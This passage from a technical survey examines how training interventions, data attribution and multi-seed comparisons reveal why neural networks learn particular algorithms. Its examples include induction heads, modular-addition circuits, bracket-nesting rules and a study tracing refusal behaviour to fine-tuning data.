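Regularization can be gentler than a clamp, because it can penalize or reward an internal pattern without fixing any activation. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) used it this way in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* on BERT, a 2018 language model that learns by filling in missing words.

Some of BERT's attention heads attend from one word to a grammatically related word, such as from a verb to its object. This syntactic attention appears abruptly in training, and shortly afterwards the model gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The order suggests that the ability depends on the attention. But when Chen and colleagues compared runs with different seeds, models with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar.

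They therefore trained models with the loss

L = L_words + λ × (sum of attention between grammatically linked words)

where L_words is the usual loss for missing words. The sum uses the largest attention weight for each linked pair. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Syntactic attention | Loss on missing words | Grammar test | Language-understanding tasks |
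|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

In the grammar test, the model chooses which of two sentences is acceptable, so guessing would score 0.5. Suppressing syntactic attention removed the abrupt improvement in grammar and lowered the final score to 0.67. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar, but they acknowledge that the model must have learned some grammar another way, because 0.67 is still well above chance. Promoting syntactic attention didn't raise the score.

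The suppressed models also improved early, at around step 6,000, which suggests that they had learned an alternative strategy that syntactic attention normally crowds out. This may be why brief suppression helped slightly, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When suppression continued past this early improvement, syntactic attention never made its usual jump, even after the researchers removed the penalty. Models did worst when the penalty ended while the alternative strategy was forming. The effect of an intervention can therefore depend on when it starts and stops, which intervening throughout training would not reveal.

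The regularizer may not meet Woodward's second condition, which requires an intervention to affect the outcome only through the variable it targets. A penalty on attention between linked words could make it harder for the model to use those words for any purpose, not just grammar. The loss and the language-understanding scores also got worse, so the harm wasn't limited to grammar. Penalizing attention between unrelated words by the same amount would be a useful comparison.

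### Removing the incentive to copy

Olsson and colleagues had suggested that the sudden formation of induction heads drives in-context learning in general. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) used a related approach to test this on larger models, by no longer rewarding induction during training. The method, Hapax, leaves the text unchanged but ignores the loss on every token that the model could predict from an earlier occurrence of the same pair of tokens. This removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model.

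The model was much worse at copying than an ordinary model. After 5,000 steps, it continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, while the ordinary model did so 93.7% of the time. A control model for which the researchers ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens they ignored rather than how many. Only one attention head ever matched repeated tokens strongly, compared with 12 of the 128 heads in the ordinary model.

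The Hapax model could still learn in context on tasks that don't involve copying, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Over 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, the Hapax model did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Both models acquired these abilities at about the same time, although only the ordinary one went through the sudden change.

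The experiment also casts doubt on Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, because it mostly picked up copying. In the Hapax model this measure got worse during training, even though the model kept up with the ordinary one on the 34 tasks. When Şahin and colleagues applied the measure only to tokens that copying couldn't predict, the sudden improvement disappeared from the ordinary model as well.

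This is good evidence that these abilities don't depend on the abrupt formation of many strong induction heads. They may still depend on the weak ones that remained. Accuracy was also low for both models, and the main comparison used one seed, although two more seeds and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

### How a clamp can mislead

Clamping shows what happens in an altered training run, and it can alter the run more than intended by disabling one part of a circuit while supplying another. When Singh and colleagues made one first-layer head attend to the previous token, the course of training hardly changed, but doing this to all eight slowed learning severely, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying.

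Clamping part of a network during training can also lead it to learn a different algorithm. In another 2024 experiment, Singh and colleagues clamped a second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label. The network still learned the task, by copying both labels from the context and then subtracting the wrong one. Without the clamp, networks didn't learn this algorithm when there were more than two labels. The researchers suspect that half-formed versions of it work too unreliably for training to build on them, which is a useful clue to why training normally produces induction instead. The experiment also shows that we have to check which algorithm a clamped network ends up running.

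When an experiment fixes weights instead of activations, slow learning may also be due to a poor fit between the fixed weights and those still being trained. Singh and colleagues gave a new network the fully trained first layer of another one. The second layer learned much faster if both networks had started from the same weights. A first layer from a different run does the same job but stores its results in different directions, which the second layer has to learn. A poor fit may also explain the second layers that failed to support in-context learning in the 2025 study.

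In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a small transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. During training, they multiplied the attention to the relevant numbers by a constant. A factor of 10 shortened the plateau, while factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened it. Starting with attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) from a trained network removed the plateau, but starting with its MLP, the part that processes each position separately, did not. They conclude that attention is the bottleneck. The scaling results support this directly. The MLP result is less convincing, because a trained MLP may not fit the new attention layer and embeddings.

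A more basic limitation is that researchers must know the circuit before they can clamp it. Singh and colleagues could supply perfect matching because they knew which label the head should attend to. Nobody can yet write down the correct activations for most of what a language model does. If researchers describe the circuit incorrectly, clamping it will test the wrong thing.

Compute is less of an obstacle than it might seem. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clamped run takes about three times as much compute per iteration as calculating a progress measure, but it can finish much sooner because the network has less to learn. Their ordinary runs took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. Still, the clearest results from clamping activations come from networks with one or two layers. For larger models, researchers have mostly changed the loss instead, which requires only a description of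 the behaviour or attention pattern they want to suppress. Şahin and colleagues also mention a 2026 method by Wang and Murfet that can speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a 3-million-parameter model by changing how much each training token counts.

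## Tracing the algorithm to the training data

Şahin and colleagues already knew what induction heads do, so they could work out which tokens these heads help predict and ignore the loss on those tokens. Data attribution instead starts with something a trained model does and looks for the training examples responsible. As Biderman and colleagues warned, we first have to decide whether we want to know how an example affected this particular training run or what would happen on average if we changed the data and trained the network again.

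### One run or the average

A training pair's average effect across runs can be very different from its effect on a single run. In an invented example, 100 runs with different seeds produce 50 Clock networks and 50 Pizza networks. Without a certain training pair, 30 of the Clock runs would have learned the Pizza, and 30 of the Pizza runs would have learned the Clock. The pair has no effect on average, but it changed which algorithm 60 of the runs learned.

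Most attribution methods address the average, as Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) explain in *MAGIC*. Let f be some quantity we measure on the trained model and f̂ a method's prediction of it. Over many seeds, the expected squared error is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

A better method can reduce the first part of the error. The second part comes from differences between seeds, so no method that uses only the data can remove it. If f is 1 for a Clock network and 0 for a Pizza network, and half the runs produce each, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25.

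Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights and the data order, so that only the choice of training data can change the result. They call this single-model attribution. It is harder than explaining the average result over many seeds, because if we could solve it for every seed, we could average the answers, but we can't recover the answer for one run from an average.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, look for training examples that drastically change the distribution of results across training runs, even if the mean stays the same. For example, an average test accuracy of 50% could mean that every run scores about 50%, or that half the runs learned a rule that always works on the test and half learned one that never does.

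### The influence function

Removing a training example and retraining the network measures that example's effect, but doing this for every example would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the effect from gradients instead. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces them to 1974 work in robust statistics.

Suppose training has minimized the average loss over N examples. If we add a small extra weight ε to one example z, a measured quantity f changes by about ε × I(z), where

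I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the trained weights, and ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z. The Hessian, H, contains the second derivatives of the average loss over the training data, which measure how sharply that loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse, H⁻¹, converts it into a change in the weights. ∇f(θ) measures how much f changes with each weight, and the ᵀ means that we multiply matching entries and add the results. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient. Each example starts with a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/N.

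A simple example is a model with one weight, θ, that learns the mean of 1, 2 and 9. If the loss on each number x is ½(θ − x)², training ends at θ = 4. Let f be θ itself, so its gradient is 1. The second derivative of each loss is also 1, so H = 1. The gradient of the loss on 9 is 4 − 9 = −5, which gives an influence of 5. With three training examples, removing 9 should therefore change θ by −5/3, to about 2.33, but retraining on 1 and 2 would give their mean, 1.5.

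| Weight given to the 9 | True result | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 3.17 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.33 |

The formula is accurate for small changes because it uses the slope at full weight. But as we reduce the weight on the 9, less data holds θ in place, so each further reduction moves θ more. Removing the 9 entirely lowers H from 1 to 2/3. Dividing 5/3 by 2/3 instead of by 1 gives the correct change of 2.5.

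For a mean, the formula understates the change by a percentage equal to the percentage of the data we remove. Its estimate is a third too small here, but would be only 0.1% too small if we removed one number out of 1,000. The effect of removing a large group is therefore harder to predict than the effect of removing a single example.

Neural networks are a further problem because the derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. In the network with two weights, the loss is flat along the line where u and v sum to 3, so H has no inverse and we can't compute the formula. The formula also omits the starting weights, which determined where on the line training ended. Mlodozeniec and colleagues partly defend influence functions by showing that they also arise as a limiting case of differentiating through the steps of training,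 a derivation that doesn't assume convexity.

### Differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the Hessian by computing the influence exactly. Their method goes back through the training run from the last update to the first and adds up all the effects of an example's weight on the final measurement. They tested its predictions by removing random 1% subsets of the data and retraining. For a small image classifier, the predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were less accurate when 20% of the data was removed, as the example with the mean suggests.

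One calculation covers every possible subset of the data, but only for one measured quantity, and it takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to handle many quantities at once. The method also works only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the data. One workaround is to start from a partly trained network, but then the method can't account for the earliest data, which may matter most for an algorithm that forms early.

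Even an exact influence can mislead us about what would happen without an example. Suppose the network with two weights gives its only training example a weight of w. Starting from u = 1 and v = 0, with a learning rate of 0.05, it has after T updates

u = 2 − (1 − 0.8w)ᵀ

where the raised T is now a power. After three updates with w = 1, u is 1.992 and its rate of change with w is only 0.096. Extrapolating to w = 0 predicts that u would have been about 1.90 without the example. In fact the network would have had nothing to learn from, and u would have stayed at 1.

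The influence is so small because slightly reducing the example's weight only slows learning, which is almost complete by then. After one update, when the network was still learning, the influence was 0.8. An influence score can therefore measure how much an example speeds up learning without showing whether the network would have learned the same thing if the example had been left out.

### From a test loss to an attention head

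Researchers usually use influence functions to trace a model's outputs to its training data, but explaining an algorithm's origin requires tracing the parts of the model that carry it out. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, an early attempt at this, recorded how much each training passage changed each weight outside the embeddings in a three-layer language model with 12.2 million parameters. The record took up about 882 GB. One neuron's weights changed sharply on passages containing "war". Removing that neuron changed the prediction in 56% of the sampled cases where the model predicted "war" before or after the removal. The method worked poorly for neurons in early layers. Such a record also can't show whether other passages would have had the same effect if the influential ones had been missing.

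Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tested that by retraining. Their method, *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changes the influence formula in two ways. First, it replaces the loss on a test example with a probe function (unrelated to the classifiers called probes), which measures how well a chosen component performs its task. For an induction head, they repeat blocks of random tokens and add up how much the head directly raises the score of each token it should copy. For a previous-token head, they measure its average attention to the preceding token.

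Second, the gradients and the Hessian cover only that head's weights:

I(z) = −∇f_head(θ)ᵀ H_head⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

For an induction head, these are the matrices that produce its queries, keys, values and output. For a previous-token head, they are only the query and key matrices. In the smallest model, those two matrices together contain 8,192 weights, so their Hessian would still have 67 million entries. Chen, Luo and Pan use an approximation called EK-FAC, which builds the Hessian from two much smaller tables, one describing the matrices' inputs and the other the gradients at their outputs.

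They applied the method to Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They scored every training sequence from the period in which the heads form, rather than searching the whole dataset. For the induction head in the 14-million-parameter model, that meant about a million sequences, from updates 1,000 to 1,999. They then retrained the models with the original seeds and data order, so their experiment concerns particular runs. In some runs they deleted the highest-scoring sequences by ignoring their gradients, and in others they inserted extra copies of them. They changed at most about 10% of the scored sequences, except for one set of copies that came to 12%. In control runs, they deleted or inserted the same number of randomly chosen sequences.

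Deleting the high-scoring sequences delayed or weakened the heads during this period, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. The random changes had little effect. This held for both kinds of head and all four sizes.

The retraining matters because the scores alone would be weak evidence. When Ilyas and Engstrom tested EK-FAC, its predictions correlated below 0.4 with the results of retraining. Chen, Luo and Pan also apply the formula in the middle of training, far from any minimum. Their claim about the top-scoring sequences as a group is therefore more trustworthy than the score of any one sequence.

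### What the influential text contains

Many of the top sequences for induction heads are very repetitive. They include XML files, LaTeX, program code, database rows and strings of gibberish such as "AczgAczgAczg". This makes sense because a model that can copy from earlier in the text will do well on them.

To test whether any repetition works equally well, Chen, Luo and Pan compared the sequences their method chose with a control set that contained the same repeated two- and three-token phrases and was similar in other ways, such as subject area. The control set helped less, so the method detects something beyond short repeated phrases, although we don't know exactly what.

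The influential sequences for one induction head overlapped heavily with those for other induction heads, but much less with those for other kinds of heads. Adding or deleting the influential sequences for one induction head also affected the others. So the data seem to favour induction in general rather than one particular head.

For larger models, the evidence is only descriptive. Chen, Luo and Pan scored text for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters but didn't retrain either model. Scoring for the larger one took 384 GPU-hours. The top-scoring sequences included alphabetical word lists and numbered episode titles, which repeat a pattern more than exact words.

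### Pace and outcome

Most importantly, the heads eventually reached a similar strength whether the researchers deleted the influential sequences or duplicated them. The sequences help explain why the heads formed when they did rather than later, but not why the model learned induction rather than something else, because it learned induction without them.

Other tests support this. Although the heads formed suddenly, the influential sequences were spread evenly over the period. Influential sequences from earlier or later in training also worked when the researchers moved them into updates 1,400 to 1,500. Even when they ignored a random 95% of the sequences in the period, the induction score still rose. The researchers conclude that ordinary text steadily builds up the incentive to learn induction, and that the influential sequences supply it in a more concentrated form.

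The distribution of the scores helps explain this. The top 10% of sequences accounted for at most half of the total influence, so deleting them left plenty of text that rewarded induction. Şahin and colleagues removed far more of the reward for copying, and their model developed only one strong induction head. Together, the experiments suggest that repetition in text causes induction heads to form, but that no particular tenth of the text is necessary.

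The data may still influence which heads perform induction. In the 160-million-parameter model, some induction heads became much weaker after an intervention, with one head's score falling by 0.26, while others became stronger. In the smallest model, the heads mostly changed in the same direction. The method would also miss indirect effects. A passage that strengthens the previous-token head helps the induction head that relies on it, but the induction head's score for that passage covers only changes to that head's own weights.

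### In-context learning again

The same changes to the data affected in-context learning. The models gained less from a long context when Chen, Luo and Pan suppressed induction heads, and more when they strengthened the heads. They call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning.

We should read the result more narrowly, because Chen, Luo and Pan used nearly the same measure as Olsson and colleagues, and that measure mostly reflects copying. The intervention may also fail Woodward's second condition, since repetitive text could teach a model to use its context through some route other than the chosen heads. Chen, Luo and Pan accept that there may be hidden common causes, but their experiment does show that the same text affects both the heads and the measure.

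### Writing text that builds induction heads

If the influential text works because of its structure, new text with the same structure should have the same effect. To test this, Chen, Luo and Pan took the top 2,000 sequences from the smallest model and asked a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to describe their patterns while ignoring their meaning. This gave around 900 distinct patterns. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a short program for each, and the researchers ran the programs to generate training text. They inserted this text shortly before or during the period when the heads form and measured the induction score at the end of the period.

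| Model | Synthetic sequences added | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

Patterns from the smallest model therefore helped models up to 11 times its size. Patterns from the 160-million-parameter model raised that model's own score only to 0.521. Chen, Luo and Pan take this as evidence that the same structures drive induction at every size, but one comparison can't rule out that DeepSeek-V3 extracted better patterns the first time.

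In the smallest model, synthetic text worked better than real influential text up to 50,000 sequences, but real text worked better at 100,000. The researchers think the synthetic text ran out of variety. Adding synthetic text had no clear effect on the models' general language modelling or recall of facts. The scores in the table come from the end of the formation period, so they again reflect the pace of formation more than its outcome.

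### Refusal without a known circuit

Like clamping, Mechanistic Data Attribution requires a component whose function we already understand. Researchers often lack such a component for behaviours like refusing a request. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) replaces the component with a simple statistical model of the behaviour.

They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into features, gave them 75 features that differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They then used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, to predict how likely the model was to begin its answer with "I can't". The coefficients are

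W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where X holds the features for each prompt, Y holds the log-probabilities of "I can't", λ sets the size of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. They call these coefficients a symbolic policy.

The method finds an example's influence by simulating one gradient step on it and calculating how W would change. The step can change W by changing the features (X) or the tendency to refuse (Y), and the method separates these two effects. The experiment used 200 prompt-response pairs, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones.

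Some of the effects were unintended. Training the model to refuse a story about murdering a warthog pushed a feature for violent scenes towards refusal, as hoped. But it also pushed a feature for requests about religious and ethnic groups towards refusal, and one for copyright permissions towards compliance.

But these are effects on the regression, which describes the model poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common outcome would score 68.0%. It beat guessing by a wider margin on a balanced set of harmful prompts, with 63.9% against 50%. These results are far from establishing which algorithm the model uses to decide, so we can't use the influences to explain where that algorithm came from.

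Habibi and colleagues also retrained the model without the pairs that seemed to have the wrong effect. On 200 test prompts, accuracy was 79.5% after training on all the pairs, 80.0% when an automatic rule chose which to remove, and 84.0% when a person reviewed the flagged pairs. The gain from human review amounts to nine prompts. The original model scored 85.0%, but it refused fewer of the harmful requests. The researchers used one seed and did not compare their choices with removing random pairs. They say that more seeds and this comparison are needed before crediting the method with the improvement.

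### When the data decide the rule

In the experiments on induction heads, changing the data mostly changed how fast the models learned. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, give a clear case where it changed the outcome. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

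A network could learn to turn statements into questions using either of two rules. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary verb. Both give the right answer on every question in the training data, but they differ on a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the linear rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

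The networks also had a second task, copying statements unchanged. Qin and colleagues changed only the statements in this task and trained 50 seeds on each version. Some statements were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end, like the first sentence about the unicorn. Others were centre-embedded, with a clause that interrupts the main one, like the second sentence. All the networks scored 100% on new questions of the kind they had trained on. But none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when they had only right-branching statements to copy, or no copying task. The networks strongly favoured the rule when they had only centre-embedded statements to copy.

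This result shows why the networks learned one rule rather than the other, since changing one property of the rest of the training data changed the rule while the question examples stayed the same. Qin and colleagues suggest that a network can predict the next word in a right-branching sentence from nearby words, but a centre-embedded clause separates a subject from its verb by a varying distance, so tracking the sentence's structure is more efficient. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment tests the effect of the sentences more directly than the reason for it. Qin and colleagues identify the rules from the networks' answers, which is enough to tell these two rules apart but doesn't show how a network computes either one.

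A second task, changing a verb from past to present tense, gave similar results. This task requires knowing whether the verb's subject is singular or plural. Under the linear rule the verb agrees with the nearest noun, and under the hierarchical rule it agrees with the subject. When only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most seeds scored below chance on right-branching sentences where the rules disagree. As the share rose to 50%, most seeds came to follow the hierarchical rule on both kinds of sentence. This suggests that developers could select an algorithm by reweighting the data.

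The kind of sentence in the training data affected which rule the networks learned, and the variety of sentences affected whether they learned a general rule at all. Qin and colleagues measured variety by counting the different sentence structures in the copying task. With fewer than 5, the networks memorized, applying the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, their accuracy on sentences where the rules give different answers kept rising and falling during training. With 50 or more, they reliably learned to apply the hierarchical rule generally.

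All of these results come from artificial languages with a 72-word vocabulary, and Qin and colleagues warn that they may not apply to larger models or to training on many tasks.

Even here, the data did not always determine the outcome. When the statements to copy were a mixture, for example 90% centre-embedded and 10% right-branching, some runs never settled on a rule. The others finished close to either 100% or 0% on the sentences that separate the rules. The average over seeds would describe almost none of these runs. The seeds that ended at 100% and those that ended at 0% trained on the same sentences, so the difference must come from something that varies with the seed, such as the starting weights or the order of the data.

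## Comparing runs that end in different algorithms

Qin and colleagues needed to train 50 networks on each version of the data to find that the seed could decide which rule a network learned. Someone who trained a single network on one of the mixtures might have reported that it leads to the hierarchical rule, or the opposite, depending on the seed.

We can learn from a single run that a setup can produce an algorithm, but almost nothing about how often it does. If one run ends in the Clock, the 95% confidence interval for the share of runs that would do so is 2.5% to 100%. If ten out of ten runs do, the lower end is still only 69%. Comparing two settings with one run each is also unreliable. If half of all runs learn the Clock under either setting, the two runs will end in different algorithms half the time, and we might wrongly attribute the difference to the setting.

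*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a circuit with specialized attention in the second layer. A network trained from one additional seed reached comparable accuracy with specialized attention in the first layer instead. Researchers who had started with that seed might have described a different circuit as the network's solution.

### Designing the comparison

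To find out how a factor affects which algorithm a network learns, we train many networks under two settings that differ only in that factor, with a new seed for each run. We then classify each trained network by its algorithm and compare the proportions between the two settings.

Suppose 10 of 50 runs learn algorithm A under one setting and 30 of 50 under the other. The effect is 60% − 20% = 40 percentage points. Its standard error is

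√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.2 × 0.8/50 + 0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.089

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 18 points either way, so the true effect probably lies between 22 and 58 points. If the counts were 1 of 5 runs and 3 of 5, the proportions would be the same, but the interval would be 55 points either way and include zero. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many runs.

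The formula fails when a proportion is 0% or 100%, because it then assigns that proportion zero uncertainty. None of Qin and colleagues' 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule from right-branching statements alone, but a true rate of up to about 7% is still compatible with that result.

Classification errors can also distort the comparison. If our test mislabels 10% of the networks of each kind, we should expect to count 26% and 58% instead of 20% and 60%, which shrinks the apparent effect from 40 points to 32. More runs won't correct this. If the test's error rate differs between the settings, it could show an effect where there is none.

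Runs still need to be classified when their scores are averaged over seeds, because the average may describe none of the networks, as with Qin and colleagues' mixtures. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), for example, some small models failed completely and others succeeded perfectly, depending on the seed, but the reported numbers are averages over ten seeds.

### What shifts the balance between Clock and Pizza

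Accuracy can't tell Clock networks from Pizza networks, so Zhong and colleagues used the scores that the two algorithms should give each candidate answer c. On a single circle, where w is the angle between consecutive numbers, these are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 5 are 120° apart, so the Pizza algorithm gives the right answer to 9 + 5 a score of cos 60° = 0.5, while the Clock algorithm gives it a score of 1.

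Their main measurement, distance irrelevance, uses the score a network gives the right answer for each pair of numbers. It is the typical spread of these scores among pairs the same distance apart, divided by their spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that distance explains nearly all the variation, as in the Pizza. The value was 0.17 for their example Pizza network and 0.85 for their example Clock network. A second measurement compares how a score changes when the first number's point moves slightly with how it changes when the second's does. The changes match in the Pizza, which uses only the average of the two points, but generally differ in the Clock, which multiplies their coordinates.

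The factor they varied was the attention rate, α. They replaced each head's attention pattern M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J gives every position the same weight. With α = 1 the network is an ordinary transformer, and with α = 0 it can't choose where to attend. Across many runs with α drawn at random, networks mostly learned the Pizza at low values and the Clock at high ones, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary lay at a higher α.

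Zhong and colleagues suggest that attention can perform the multiplication the Clock needs, and that the other layers, which become more capable as the network widens, can easily compute the absolute values the Pizza needs. This explanation fits both results. But α remains part of the network after training, so it affects both which algorithms the network can run and which it tends to learn, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

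The plots of this boundary also leave out most of the networks, because only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy placed the numbers on circles. Others arranged them on lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later work. The result therefore covers only which circular algorithm a network learns, if it learns one.

Researchers also disagree about whether these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied all the neurons behind each learned representation as a group. They compared hundreds of circuits and concluded that networks with fixed attention and networks with learned attention run the same algorithm on equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* gives a more abstract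 account that agrees with this. If this is right, the attention rate affects only how a network carries out one algorithm.

### Nesting or counting brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is balanced. A network could count, accepting any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Or it could check nesting, which also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right. The two rules give different answers on strings such as "())(", which passes the first test and fails the second. Li and colleagues kept such strings out of the training data, so both rules fitted every training example.

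Li and colleagues trained 15 networks for each combination of three depths, two widths and three levels of weight decay, using five sets of starting weights and three data orders. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the ordinary kind. They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings for which the two rules give different answers. On these strings, a network that follows the counting rule perfectly would score 0%, and one that follows the nesting rule perfectly would score 100%.

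| Layers | Networks | Scored 0% (counting) | Scored at least 90% (close to nesting) | Judged by the first bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | 0 |

Depth clearly matters, since no one-layer network learned to nest. Whether two layers favour nesting more than three depends on the score we use as the threshold for nesting. With a threshold of 90%, the difference is 2 points, with an interval of about 11 either way. But 20 of the three-layer networks scored below 10%, compared with about 2 of the two-layer ones, a difference of 20 points with an interval of about 9. The scores peak near 90%, so a threshold there separates networks that behave much alike. It would be better to put the threshold in a gap between clusters. The intervals are also slightly too narrow, because runs that share starting weights or data order aren't fully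 independent.

Weight decay made counting more common in networks with one or three layers and nesting more common in networks with two. Anyone who says that weight decay favours the simpler rule would have to explain why nesting is simpler in two-layer networks but counting is simpler in the others.

The 18 networks in the last column all trained without weight decay. They accepted a separating string if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it would have misclassified half of the unbalanced ones. Li and colleagues suspect this behavior is left over from early training, since many one-layer networks that ended up counting had passed through a phase with about the same score.

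Li and colleagues also tried to classify networks from their attention to ordinary strings. Some attention heads track the places where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Of the deeper networks with such a head, 96% scored above 50% on the separating strings, although about a third of the networks that scored above 50% had no such head. But when they flattened the attention of networks with the most common type of these heads, the networks got better at checking nesting. So a feature can show which rule a network uses without helping the network apply it. Such a feature is enough for counting how many networks learn each rule, or for checking an attempt to select one of the rules on purpose, as in *Patterning* (2026), but it doesn't explain how the network checks nesting.

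### Separate basins or slower runs

When two finished networks differ, one may simply be further along in learning. This possibility arises in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), which compares copies of BERT that had learned, among other tasks, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. Some had learned to rely on shared words, and others on syntax. Those that relied on shared words tended to accept that "The dog scared the cat" implies "The dog was scared by the cat".

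Juneja and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line between two networks' weights, θ_A and θ_B:

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

where α now runs from 0 to 1. If the loss rises on the way, a barrier separates the two, and they lie in different basins. Networks that judged by shared words had little or no barrier between them, and the same was true of networks that used syntax, but there were large barriers between the two groups.

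A barrier alone doesn't prove that two networks run different algorithms. Suppose a network outputs u × v × x and must turn 2 into 6. The weights u = 3 and v = 1 multiply the input by 3, as do u = −3 and v = −1, so both solutions have no error. Halfway between them, both weights are zero and the loss is 36. Renumbering a network's neurons can also create a barrier without changing what it computes. Juneja and colleagues checked for this and found that the neurons already lined up, but the main evidence for different strategies is that the groups of networks gave different answers on sentences designed to distinguish those strategies.

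Saphra, one of the researchers, explained in The Gradient that the worse group might still have been an earlier stage that every run passes through, in which case the seed would have affected only the speed of training. To check, they examined checkpoints from networks trained to recognize paraphrased questions. Networks near the edge of the worse group tended to move towards the better one, but those near its centre became more firmly attached to it as training went on. So some runs were only slower to reach the better group, while others were trapped in the worse one, at least for as long as training lasted.

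The bracket networks need the same check. By Li and colleagues' criterion, only 53% had settled on a high or low score before training ended, and those that learned nesting often did so long after mastering ordinary strings. Longer training might therefore shrink or widen some of the differences in the table.

### Clusters near the threshold of a capability

Separate clusters can also make a gradual change look sudden. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest networks all failed. Once networks had at least three layers, or two heads per layer, their scores split into a low cluster and a high one, and the share of networks in the high cluster grew gradually with size.

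In an invented example, successful networks score 90% and the others score 5%. Across four increasing network sizes, the share that succeed is 30%, 45%, 55% and 70%. The average score rises steadily, from about 31% to 43%, 52% and 65%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90% between the second size and the third. Someone who trains one network per size will probably see a jump somewhere, and might conclude that a network of that size can learn something smaller ones can't. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because it produces unrelated starting weights at each size.

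Zhao and colleagues checked whether strict scoring had created the clusters by repeating the analysis with a measure based on the loss, and the clusters remained.

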